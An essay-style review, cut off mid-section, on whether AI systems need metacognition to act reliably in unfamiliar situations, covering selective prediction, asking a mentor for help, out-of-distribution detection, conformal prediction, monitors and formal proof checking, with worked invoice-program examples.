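People often cope with problems that no calculation could solve, and Johnson and colleagues ask what AI developers could learn from how they do it. People use rules of thumb, stories about what might happen, and formal methods such as a doctor's risk score. Johnson and colleagues call these object-level strategies and argue that people also need ways to manage them. In one of their examples, a leading cardiologist who doesn't understand a patient's symptoms consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better. The cardiologist first has to recognize that the usual methods don't fit the case.

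The invoice-paying program would have similar problems with its first partial refund in a foreign currency. It would need a way to look up the exchange rate. It may also have learned from foreign payments to convert at today's rate, and from refunds to return a fixed share of what the customer paid. If the exchange rate has moved, these rules give different amounts, and the program would need a way to choose between them. If the currency has collapsed, one of the rules could produce a refund larger than the original payment, and the program would need a way to recognize that this is absurd. Johnson and colleagues call these three jobs input-seeking, conflict resolution and outcome monitoring. They argue that an AI system that did them well would be less confident in new situations, more consistent across similar ones, and better at finding gaps in its own training data.

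The claims about people rest on research into how people choose between strategies and what psychologists mean by wisdom, but Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that they extend these claims to AI "by analogy". They also cite evidence that language models invent answers and misjudge their own abilities, and they point out that AI systems struggle in unfamiliar environments. But these weaknesses needn't have the same cause. A model might fail at an unfamiliar task because it never learned the relevant facts. In that case, better self-assessment would help it decline the task but not complete it.

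The analogy is also weaker because, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge, human metacognition serves largely to save scarce mental effort. A person can't try every strategy on every problem, so it helps to choose one early. A computer might be able to run them all and compare the results. It would still have to choose between the results, but it might do so very differently from a person.

Choosing between rules doesn't obviously require metacognition either. The invoice program could learn another rule, such as "for refunds, ignore today's exchange rate", without assessing its own abilities. Even if we called this rule metacognitive, it could fail in a new situation like any other rule, because the program would have learned it from past cases. Learned self-assessment can fail in the same way, since trained confidence becomes less accurate on unfamiliar material. Sometimes a simple rule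 also works well without metacognition to manage it. Johnson and colleagues point out that rules of thumb can outperform elaborate analysis in unfamiliar settings, because they use only a few important facts and so are less likely to depend on accidents of past data.

Finally, Johnson and colleagues mean more by metacognition than accurate confidence. They are mainly interested in "perspectival metacognition", which includes seeking other people's views and balancing their interests. A model could be perfectly calibrated on factual questions and still be bad at this, so most of the experiments on confidence neither support nor refute their proposal.

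### The metacognitive loop

*Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (Anderson and Perlis, 2005) aims to solve brittleness, in which a system that works well on its intended task fails completely when conditions change slightly. The paper describes a driverless vehicle in a robot race that kept trying to drive through a fence it couldn't detect, and a satellite that followed a command to turn away from Earth. The satellite had no instruction to turn back, and its operators could no longer reach it.

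Their remedy is a metacognitive loop with three steps. The system notes an anomaly, which is a difference between what it expected and what happened, then assesses it and puts a response in place. If the vehicle had expected to move forward, it could have noticed that it wasn't moving, even though it couldn't see the fence. Without working out why, it could then have reversed, tried another route or called for help.

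Anderson and Perlis also cite evidence about people. Students who judge the difficulty of material more accurately tend to do better academically, and people with frontal lobe damage have trouble when a word they learned for big things starts to mean small things. This evidence is suggestive at best. Good students may simply be better both at the material and at judging its difficulty, and frontal lobe damage can affect much more than metacognition.

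Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006), in *The metacognitive loop I*, tested the idea directly by comparing the same learning program with and without a loop. The program moved around a grid of 64 squares with a reward or penalty in each of two opposite corners. It used Q-learning, a standard method that stores an estimated value *Q* for each action *a* in each square *s*. After every action, it updates the estimate:

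$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\bigr]$$

Here *r* is the reward the program has just received, *s′* is the square it has reached, and *b* stands for the actions it could take from there. The learning rate *α*, set to 0.5, controls how quickly new experience replaces old, and *γ*, set to 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. The program usually took the action with the highest value, but 5% of the time it moved at random to explore.

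After 10,000 actions, the researchers abruptly changed the rewards. A large change was to swap a reward of 10 with a penalty of 10, and a small one was to swap rewards of 19 and 21. They tested 22 such changes, ran each one 20 times, and measured the average reward over the next 10,000 actions as a share of the ideal. The loops all waited for three surprises before responding:

| Version | Response after three surprises | Share of ideal reward |
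|---|---|---|
| No loop | None | 0.530 |
| Simple loop, watching the size of rewards | Forget everything and start again | 0.545 |
| Sensitive loop, also watching how often rewards came | Forget everything and start again | 0.546 |
| Sensitive loop | Explore 80% of the time for 2,000 actions | 0.510 |
| Sensitive loop | Explore 80% of the time at first, falling to 5% | 0.526 |
| Sophisticated loop, rating how serious the surprises were | Start again or explore more, depending on the rating | 0.567 |

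The best loop raised the average by 7%. The program without a loop did worse after larger changes, so a loop helped most there. After small changes, the simple loop did slightly worse than no loop because it threw away knowledge that was still mostly correct.

Two of the loops detected changes but still did worse overall than the program without a loop, because they spent so long exploring. The exploration helped later, though. Over the last 2,000 actions, the version that had steadily explored reached 0.70, compared with 0.60 for the program without a loop. If Anderson and colleagues had run the test for longer, this version might have done better overall.

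Shakarian describes a related result, that even a very accurate error detector may not make a classifier more accurate, because knowing that one label is wrong doesn't show which of the others is right. A poor detector can still be useful if a better answer is available elsewhere. In one system for solving mathematics problems, fewer than half of the detector's warnings were correct, but the system passed the flagged problems to a stronger model and reached 88% accuracy.

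The grid experiment is good evidence that a monitoring component can help a learner adapt, but Anderson and colleagues say the component wasn't necessary, because a program that keeps learning and exploring will eventually adapt anyway. They expect such a component to matter more for systems that stop learning once they are in use, but their experiment didn't include any of these systems. A language model whose parameters stay fixed during use is one example.

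The loop also has two weaknesses. It can miss changes in places the program avoids, so a penalty that has become a reward may go unnoticed for a long time. It also reacts only after something has gone wrong. Three bad surprises were tolerable for the grid program, but even one might be too many for a surgical robot. To avoid the first mistake, a system has to recognize the danger before it acts.

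### Two worlds with the same past

Suppose the invoice program has learned from 10,000 invoices, all from domestic suppliers, and paid each one in full. It then receives its first invoice from abroad. The law might require the company to withhold part of the payment as tax, or it might require the company to pay in full. The 10,000 domestic invoices would be identical in either case.

The program's training would then be identical too, so it must behave in the same way in both worlds. If it withholds the tax with probability *q*, its chance of error is *q* in the world where it should pay in full and 1 − *q* in the world where it should withhold. These add up to 1, so

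$$\max(q,\; 1-q) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In at least one of the worlds, the program is wrong at least half the time. A larger model or another million domestic invoices wouldn't help, because the argument holds for any model size and any number of invoices.

Now let the program pass the invoice to an accountant. If a mistake costs 1 and asking costs *c*, a program that always asks loses exactly *c* in both worlds. A program that asks with probability *s* and otherwise picks an action makes a loss that, averaged over the two worlds, is

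$$\frac{1-s}{2} + cs$$

The program's loss in the worse world is at least this large. When *c* is below one half, the expression is smallest at *s* = 1, so always asking gives the best protection. When *c* is above one half, tossing a coin protects better. If a wrong payment costs $1,000 and a question costs $50, always asking limits the loss to $50, while a program that never asks has an expected loss of at least $500 in one of the worlds.

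This is the worst case, and someone who knows how likely each world is can do better. The best-known rule for this comes from C. K. Chow. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites his 1957 work on character recognition as the start of research on systems that may decline to answer. The same rule can be used to decide when an agent should ask a person for help. In this example, it means acting only if one answer is at least 95% likely to be right.

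The program can't get this probability from the domestic invoices, because they fit both worlds equally well. It has to come from prior knowledge, meaning anything the program has apart from those invoices. A program with access to the country's tax law could rule out one of the worlds and would not need to ask. The two-worlds argument applies only when nothing available to the system shows which world is the real one.

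Without some prior assumptions, however, the argument would require the program to ask whenever some conceivable world called for a different action, and the program would never pay anything. The next domestic invoice also looks like all the others, but the government might have changed the tax rules overnight. A useful theory of when to decline therefore needs assumptions about which possible worlds the program should consider.

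### Acting only when the possible rules agree

In 2008 Li, Littman and Walsh proposed a framework called "knows what it knows", in which a learner must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know". It learns the right answer after saying "I don't know", but can say this only a limited number of times.

A program with a short list of possible rules can easily avoid mistakes by asking a few questions. Suppose there are eight possible rules for taxing foreign invoices, and one is correct. The program keeps every rule that fits the answers so far. If all the remaining rules give the same result for an invoice, it applies that result. If they give different results, it asks which is correct, and the answer eliminates at least one rule. The program therefore never makes a mistake, and it asks at most seven times before only the correct rule is left.

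Li, Littman and Walsh called this "self-aware learning", but the program in the example only checks whether the rules on a list, each of which might describe the world, lead to the same action. It has no model of its own abilities. The guarantee fails if the true rule isn't on the list, because all the remaining rules could then agree on a wrong answer.

A long list can require too many questions. Suppose payments above some limit need a manager's signature, and the limit is unknown but lies between $1,000 and $2,000. In the worst case, the amounts arrive one cent apart, and the program has to ask about nearly 100,000 of them. If amounts could be any fraction of a cent, the questions might never end. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that learners that see one case at a time can't master even simple rules of this kind when the cases can come in any order.

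They avoid the problem by letting the system see a batch of new cases, without the answers, before it decides which to decline. Their algorithm first learns a rule from labeled training cases in the usual way. It then searches for another rule of the same general type that agrees with the first on nearly all the training cases but disagrees on many of the new ones. If it finds one, the training data give it little basis for choosing between the two rules, so it declines every case on which they disagree and searches again.

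Goldwasser and colleagues prove a guarantee for this method however different the new cases are. Let *P* be the source of the training cases and *Q* the source of the new ones. With high probability,

$$\Pr_P(\text{declined}) + \Pr_Q(\text{answered and wrong}) \le \varepsilon$$

Ignoring constants and logarithms, *ε* is about

$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{d/n}$$

where *n* is the number of training cases and *d* measures how flexible the type of rule is. With *d* = 10 and 100,000 training cases, *ε* would be about 1%. If the new cases came from the same source as the training cases, the error would be closer to *d*/*n*, or 0.01%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this difference is unavoidable, so protection against arbitrary new cases requires far more data.

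The guarantee doesn't limit how many new cases the system declines, so it may decline all of them if they have nothing in common with the training cases. If it answered them instead, an adversary who found a single error could repeat that case forever, and the number of mistakes could grow without limit.

The guarantee also assumes that the right answer to a given case never changes. It could protect the invoice program from errors on strange new invoices, but not from a tax rise that changes the right answer while invoices look the same. It also assumes that some rule of the chosen type is always correct. If even the best rule is wrong 1% of the time, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals much below 10%, the square root of 1%.

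In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a system on handwritten lower-case letters and tested it on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. The simplest version of their second algorithm looks only at unlabeled training and test images. Most of the images it declined to classify were capitals, and it was accurate on the rest. This directly tests a monitoring component in an unfamiliar setting, though the test is very simple. Because the component didn't examine the classifier, it could protect any classifier trained on the same letters.

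### When a mistake can't be undone

An agent makes many decisions, so even a small risk of a catastrophic mistake adds up. A robot with a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster at each step has a 63% chance of causing at least one within 1,000 steps. Agents usually learn by trial and error, but they can't identify fatal actions this way because they would have to take one to find out.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. As in the two-worlds argument, the agent can't tell which is which, and it can't learn by trial and error because its first choice is permanent. The paper's solution is to let the agent ask a mentor, who shows it what to do.

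An agent that can ask a mentor for help also has to know when to ask. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that, without further assumptions, any agent either needs constant supervision or, in the worst case, is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. This is true even if the mentor could always avoid catastrophe.

To escape this dilemma, they assume that advice for one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. Let *μ*(*s*, *a*) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, and let *π*(*s*) be what the mentor would do there. For any other situation *s′*,

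$$\bigl|\mu(s, \pi(s)) - \mu(s, \pi(s'))\bigr| \le L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert$$

The right-hand side is a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as safe for a similar 3.1 mm spot. Another assumption is that an agent could learn the mentor's behavior if mistakes were harmless.

At each step, the agent predicts what the mentor would do, then searches its record of past questions for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is similar enough to the current one, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. As the number of steps grows, both the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks shrink toward zero. In their later paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that such an agent also earns nearly as much reward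 as the mentor.

This could take a very long time in practice. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the upper limit on the number of questions over *T* steps grows in proportion to

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

The table shows what this means for a million steps, leaving out the constants:

| Numbers describing each situation | Questions | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% |
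| 10 | 534,000 | 53% |
| 100 | 934,000 | 93% |

A camera image contains millions of numbers, so an agent that compared raw images might have to ask at almost every step. These figures are upper limits for an agent that starts with no knowledge. Plaut and colleagues expect that some initial training data would reduce them considerably.

The agent also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which is much the same as a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases. Plaut and colleagues call this a major open problem. The agent is also guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor, so the guarantee is of little use if the mentor doesn't understand the new situation either.

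### Does the system need a model of itself?

These results all require something that can recognize when past experience doesn't settle what to do and stop the system from acting, but none requires the system to have a model of itself. The "knows what it knows" learner uses a list of possible rules, Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithms compare new cases with old ones, and Plaut and colleagues' agent uses a record of past advice. Even that record could be kept outside the agent. For example, a clerk who took every foreign invoice to the accountant would protect the company just as well, even if the payment program had no information about its own limits.

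The case for withholding action also depends on how much harm that does. In the two-worlds argument, the loss from withholding action is at most *c*, but in a new situation *c* may also be unknown. If the foreign supplier charges a $5,000 penalty for late payment and the accountant is away, asking could be worse than a wrong payment. When Waymo's driverless taxis waited for advice at dark traffic lights during the San Francisco power cut, waiting became more harmful as more cars did it. A car moving at speed may have no harmless way to wait.

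A model of itself could still help a system by reducing how often it asks. Unfamiliar cases aren't always difficult, so a system that asks about all of them will ask many unnecessary questions. Suppose the program receives 100 unfamiliar invoices and would handle 80 of them correctly. A question costs $50 and a wrong payment $1,000, as before:

| Policy | Questions | Wrong payments | Total cost |
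|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 20 | $20,000 |
| Ask about every unfamiliar invoice | 100 | 0 | $5,000 |
| Ask only about the 20 it would get wrong | 20 | 0 | $1,000 |
| Ask about 15 of those 20 and 20 of the other 80 | 35 | 5 | $6,750 |
| Same self-assessment, asking more often | 74 | 0.7 | $4,400 |

Perfect self-assessment would save $4,000 compared with asking about everything. But the fourth policy costs more than asking about everything, because the program recognizes only three-quarters of its mistakes and the five it misses are so expensive. If the program's confidence scores follow bell curves, its AUROC is about 0.83, higher than most models achieved in the studies of factual questions. With the best threshold, the program would ask about 74 invoices and save about $600.

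Finding that threshold requires a record of the program's results on foreign invoices, which doesn't exist at first. So it is safer for the program to start by asking the accountant about every unfamiliar invoice, and to rely on its own confidence only after the accountant's answers have shown how far to trust it.

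## Can reliability in new situations come from somewhere else?

A system that can't assess itself can still be reliable in a new situation if something else prevents or catches its mistakes. A proof checker can catch errors in a mathematical argument, a colleague can catch a doctor's mistakes, and broader training can make fewer situations new. Most of these substitutes depend on a rule, a record or a person that is still right after the situation has changed.

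### Capability without built-in self-reference

The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, argues that AI became very capable without anyone designing it to represent itself. Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had led many readers, including Aaronson, to expect self-reference to be the key to intelligence. But language models now outperform most people at most well-defined intellectual tasks, though their developers didn't build in any special mechanism for self-reference. The models can discuss themselves, just as they can discuss Pokémon or plate tectonics, because they learned to predict text about almost everything. Aaronson compares them to ordinary computers, which can run programs that take their own code as input, but only because they can run any program.

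This is a good argument against the idea that developers must design self-reference into a system before it can be intelligent. It has little bearing on reliability, because a model can outperform most people on average and still give no sign of which of its answers are wrong.

Self-assessment may also have emerged without anyone designing it, a possibility that Aaronson allows for self-reference in general but doesn't find a useful way to think about language models. Aaronson credits the models' success to prediction, and training a model to predict rewards it for honest probabilities. In the first stage of training, a model's score for each token is the logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. Suppose "March" follows a certain phrase 70% of the time. If the model gives "March" a probability of *q*, and we count everything else as a single alternative, its average score is

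$$0.7 \ln q + 0.3 \ln (1-q)$$

which is highest when *q* is 0.7. This may be part of the reason that Kadavath and colleagues found well-calibrated token probabilities in large models as early as 2022. But the 70% is the chance that people write "March", not the chance that "March" is true. If most texts repeat the same mistake about a botanist's birthday, an excellent predictor will be confident of the mistake.

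Later training can also undo the benefit. When Damani and colleagues rewarded a model only for right answers, its calibration on unfamiliar questions got worse. So developers may have to make sure that training doesn't weaken a model's self-assessment, even if they don't have to build it in.

In a comment under Aaronson's post, Alexis Hunt suggests that the kind of self-reference that matters most for intelligence is reasoning about one's own thinking. Hunt adds that developers already supply a limited version of this from outside by using models to supervise the training of other models. If such supervision works well enough, a system may not need to judge itself.

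### Checking the answer instead of the system

Mathematics offers the best example of an outside check. According to Bill Gasarch's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both proved in November 2026 that VP ≠ VNP, settling a question that had been open since the late 1970s. The question concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. If the rows are *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly. The proofs show that no method using only addition and multiplication can calculate the permanent comparably quickly, because the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

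Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that a well-known research program had tried to separate the two functions using algebraic geometry, and that Anthropic's proof uses essentially none. The problem was unsolved and the solution didn't follow the route experts had laid out, so the situation was about as new as mathematics can offer. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so nobody had to rely on the model's confidence.

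Lean works on new problems because the rules of inference are the same for a new theorem as for an old one. Many other checks don't have this advantage. Suppose a company checks its invoice program with a second program that recalculates the sales tax. If the government raises the tax and nobody updates the second program, it will approve the wrong amounts and reject the right ones.

Even in Lean, someone has to check that the computer is verifying the intended theorem. Gasarch warns in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that a theorem can change meaning when translated into Lean. For example, if a formal version of VP ≠ VNP left out multiplication, Lean would accept a proof of a true but trivial statement. The risk is greater when the same system writes both versions, as Claude did, according to the journalist 张 in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*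 (2026).

Still, checking a statement is much easier than checking a proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 199-page proof by an OpenAI model about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function. A mathematician can read those nine lines and have Lean check the proof.

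That proof was part of an October 2026 release of 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, which also shows what happens without a formal check. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced Lean versions of "many of the proofs", and Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the problems have a complete one. OpenAI warned in the release notes, which Fortnow quotes in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some of the rest "could have issues". It withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. Fourteen more proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

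A check has to be very strict when most attempts fail. The model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems. Suppose it had written a supposed proof for every one of them, and the check accepted all the right proofs but let some wrong ones through:

| Share of wrong proofs the check accepts | Right proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 372 | 0 | 0% |
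| 1% | 372 | 36 | 9% |
| 10% | 372 | 363 | 49% |

Even if a reviewer caught nine out of ten wrong proofs, about half of the proofs they approved would be wrong. Better self-assessment would help, because the model could withhold its doubtful proofs from the reviewer.

With a perfect check, self-assessment no longer affects how many errors get through, but it can save effort. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. At $500 each, the 3,628 failed attempts would have cost about $1.8 million, and a model that could predict half of those failures would have saved about $900,000.

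### When there is no cheap check

Most work has no checker like Lean. A doctor may not learn for months whether a diagnosis was right. An agent that repairs software can run tests, but they may miss a fault it has introduced. If two companies claim the same debt, the invoice program can't look up whom to pay, because the answer may depend on a court case that hasn't happened yet. And a check on an irreversible action is useful only if it comes before the action.

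In such cases people often use another AI model as the checker. This can work well when checking is easier than solving, as it was for Li and colleagues' web-searching agents. But Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers of software repairs did little better than chance, so a company can't assume that an outside check will be better than self-assessment.

One might object that a model and its checker together form a metacognitive system, so the VP ≠ VNP proofs don't count against the need for metacognition. Whether the combination qualifies depends on the definition, and Liu and colleagues list several that give different answers. One defines metacognition as a model's ability to evaluate its competence from its own internal representations, so Lean's checks wouldn't count. Another, by Fleig-Goldstein, concerns a model's capacity to maintain its performance by changing strategy when the task changes.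 A model that tried a new approach whenever Lean rejected its proof might meet that definition.

Under the broad definition, every check counts as part of the system's metacognition, so any system that catches its mistakes has metacognition, and the claim about new situations is almost trivial. Lean doesn't meet the narrower definition used here, because it checks a proof regardless of who wrote it and makes no prediction about the next one. The VP ≠ VNP proofs are therefore an example of reliability on a new problem that didn't require self-assessment, though in a field with an unusually good check.

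### Training on more kinds of situation

Developers can also try to make fewer situations new by training a system on a wider range of cases. Suppose 10% of the invoice program's cases are unlike anything in its training, and it gets half of those wrong. It then makes 50 such errors per 1,000 invoices. If broader training reduces the new cases to 1% and the program still gets half of them wrong, it makes only 5. A monitor would have to catch 90% of the original errors to do as well, and few of the monitors that researchers have tested come close to that rate.

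Broader training can also include facts that past invoices don't contain, such as a foreign country's tax law. Language models are trained on much more than examples of the task they are given, which may be why they can handle many situations in which earlier systems would have failed.

Benchmarks for unfamiliar tasks show how hard it is to tell whether a model has become better at new situations or has met more situations like those in the test. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles that its designers intend to be easy for people and hard for AI. In the first two versions, a system sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports how some leading systems of the time did on both:

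| System | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at medium effort | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| ARChitects, from a 2024 competition | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| Icecuber, from a 2020 competition | 17.0% | 1.6% |

The designers generally treat scores below 5% as noise, so none of these systems had a meaningful score on the second version. The new puzzles may simply require more steps, so the drop doesn't prove that o3 had merely adapted to the old ones. But people could solve them, since the designers removed any test puzzle that fewer than two people had solved.

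These scores are from May 2025 and don't describe current models, but they illustrate a general problem that *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives as a reason for changing the format. Even a carefully built set of fixed puzzles tests novelty less well as developers expand their training data to target it. A higher score then shows that broader training works for puzzles of that kind, but not how the model would handle other kinds.

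The third version therefore uses small interactive games. An agent gets no instructions and must explore, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the scoring also compares how many actions people and AI systems need, so an agent can't get full credit by trying everything.

*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that requires no training. It keeps a map of the game states it has reached and decides which actions to try next. In a preview of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels across six games and came third on the private leaderboard, well ahead of agents built on the leading language models of the time. The map shows which parts of the game the program hasn't explored, but the program doesn't need to estimate its own ability. In this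 unfamiliar setting, keeping systematic records made up for the lack of experience better than a language model's broad training did.

These scores don't show whether agents that did better also knew their limits better, because the benchmarks measure success and efficiency rather than confidence. Researchers could find out by asking an agent, before each level, to estimate its chance of finishing within a set number of actions. Where researchers did measure both performance and knowledge of limits, as in Barkan and colleagues' programming tasks, the two were weakly related.

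Broader training is also limited to what had happened or what someone had imagined by the time it ended. It will not include a tax law passed next year. Success also encourages people to use a system in more places. If a company's invoice program starts making fewer errors and the company extends it to ten more countries, the share of new cases may rise back to where it was, and by then the staff may have stopped checking.

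### Why a detector can't recognize everything new

A monitor that learns from past cases can fail on the same new cases as the system it watches. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends their 2022 work, examines when a system can learn to recognize unfamiliar inputs at all. The system learns from labeled examples of known classes and then meets a mixture of known and unknown ones. It has to classify the known cases and flag the unknown ones, without having seen any unknown examples during training. Fang and colleagues call the problem learnable if some algorithm approaches the best available rule as the number of examples grows, whichever of the possible mixtures it meets.

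They prove that no algorithm can do this in general if unfamiliar cases can overlap with ordinary ones. A simplified example illustrates why. Suppose ordinary invoices are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000, and the program has to flag fraudulent ones by their amount, having seen only ordinary invoices. The fraudulent invoices might all be above $1,000, or they might all be between $900 and $1,000:

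| Rule | If fraud is above $1,000 | If fraud is between $900 and $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Flag amounts above $1,000 | No mistakes | Misses all the fraud |
| Flag amounts above $900 | Catches all the fraud, but flags 10% of ordinary invoices | Catches all the fraud, but flags 10% of ordinary invoices |

If fraud is common enough, each rule is best in one of the two cases. As with the two possible tax laws, the program's training invoices would be the same in both cases, so it can't learn from them which rule to use.

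Even when unfamiliar and ordinary cases never overlap, the system still has to learn where the ordinary cases end. Fang and colleagues prove that, for rules based on a standard type of neural network, detecting unfamiliar cases is then learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. With a finite number, a system could eventually see every ordinary input and treat anything else as new. But a finite number can still be far too large for this to work in practice. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 2<sup>784</sup> possible versions, a number with 237 digits.

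Some results are more encouraging. A program can learn to detect unfamiliar images when they differ clearly from the known ones in both content and style. An invoice program could thus learn to flag a holiday photograph, though its owner would worry more about other mistakes. Fang and colleagues conclude that people should design different detectors for different settings rather than expect one to work everywhere.

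Whether a detector can be learned also depends on the standard it must meet. Fang and colleagues require a single rate of improvement that holds for every possible mixture. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker, "non-uniform" standard. They also point out that detectors work reasonably well in practice. The weaker standard doesn't help the fraud detector, because no number of ordinary invoices would show where the fraud is. Goldwasser and colleagues' method avoids some of these limits by examining a batch of the new cases before deciding which to decline.

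### A guarantee that lasts until the world changes

Conformal prediction is a popular way to put a guaranteed margin around a system's predictions. It uses only a record of past errors, so it works with any system, even one that assesses itself poorly. It assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely.

Suppose the invoice program forecasts suppliers' bills so that the company can set money aside. On nine past bills, the real amount minus the forecast, in dollars and sorted from lowest to highest, was

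$$-9,\; -6,\; -4,\; -1,\; 1,\; 3,\; 5,\; 8,\; 14$$

The company wants to have enough money at least 80% of the time. If the tenth bill is exchangeable with the other nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. The chance that it takes one of the first eight places, and so is no larger than the eighth of the nine past errors, is 8 in 10. That error is $8, so the company adds $8 to the forecast. In general, with *n* past errors and a target of 1 − *α*, the margin is the error at position

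$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here *n* is 9 and *α* is 0.2, so *k* is 8. The guarantee doesn't depend on the forecasts being good. Bad forecasts just lead to a wider margin.

Now suppose a tax rise adds $10 to every bill, and the program doesn't know about it. The same nine errors would have been

$$1,\; 4,\; 6,\; 9,\; 11,\; 13,\; 15,\; 18,\; 24$$

Only three of them are within the $8 margin, so the company would have enough money about a third of the time, not the 80% it would expect from its records. After nine bills under the new tax, it could calculate a new margin of $18 and the guarantee would hold again. Until then, the company would get no warning from the method. Statisticians have extended the method to some kinds of change by giving more weight to the past cases that most resemble the new ones, but this requires knowing how the mix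 of cases has changed. The extension doesn't help when bills that look the same as earlier ones have a different right answer.

The guarantee is an average over all cases, so it can hide failures even when nothing has changed. Suppose 80 of 100 bills are domestic and 20 are foreign. If the margin is large enough for 95% of the domestic bills but only 20% of the foreign ones, it covers 76 + 4 = 80 bills, which meets an 80% guarantee.

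### An imperfect monitor can still help

A monitor doesn't need to recognize every new case to be useful, as long as it notices some of the system's mistakes. What matters is how often it fails when the system fails:

$$P(\text{uncaught error}) = P(\text{system wrong}) \times P(\text{monitor misses it} \mid \text{system wrong})$$

Suppose the invoice program gets 200 of 1,000 unfamiliar invoices wrong, and a monitor misses 30% of these errors. That leaves 60 uncaught errors. A second monitor that also misses 30%, independently of the first, would reduce them to 18. But if it misses the same errors as the first, all 60 remain.

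One language model may not reliably catch another's mistakes in a new situation. Moran and Whiting found that models largely agree about which questions are hard, and many models learn from much of the same text, so they may share misconceptions too. Asking the same model again is even less likely to help, because it may give the same wrong answer with the same confidence. A monitor that draws on different information has a better chance. For example, a rule that rejects any refund larger than the original payment will catch some absurd results even when the model misses them, and a news alert about tax changes will catch a problem that isn't visible in any invoice.

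Adding monitors also adds false alarms, which take up people's time. If two independent monitors each flag 10% of correct payments, together they flag 19%.

### How do people manage?

People often misjudge their own competence and still cope with new situations, which suggests that AI systems might too. The best-known evidence of this misjudgment comes from the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who tested people on grammar, logic and humor in 1999. Those in the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at about the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people often need the same skills to do a task well as to recognize when it is done badly.

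Other psychologists dispute this explanation, because the same pattern can appear when everyone is equally bad at self-assessment. Suppose people tend to think they are above average and have only a vague sense of where they stand, so that

$$\text{estimated percentile} = 65 + 0.3 \times (\text{actual percentile} - 50)$$

The bottom quarter, whose actual percentile averages 12.5, will place themselves at about 54, overestimating by about 41 points. The top quarter, who average 87.5, will place themselves at about 76, underestimating by about 11, though both groups follow the same rule. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller made a similar argument in 2002, and Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski found little sign of the Dunning-Kruger effect in 2020 using methods that avoid the problem. But in 2021 Rachel Jansen and colleagues found in large samples that low scorers were somewhat worse at telling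 whether their answers were right.

The dispute is about whether unskilled people judge their own ability less accurately than skilled people do. Neither side claims that people in general judge themselves accurately, and in the memory studies that Nelson and Narens describe, people also predicted their own results poorly. According to Liu and colleagues, weak students often overestimate themselves and prepare too little, while underconfident students may waste effort on things they already know. Training and experience can reduce both problems.

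Much of people's reliability must therefore come from elsewhere. Medical schools set exams, and a licensing body decides who may practice. Airlines put two pilots in the cockpit and give them checklists, and companies pay outside accountants to audit their books. These institutions judge people by their record or their work instead of their confidence, much as Lean checks proofs.

Second opinions are effective partly because people make different mistakes. If three doctors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right

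$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

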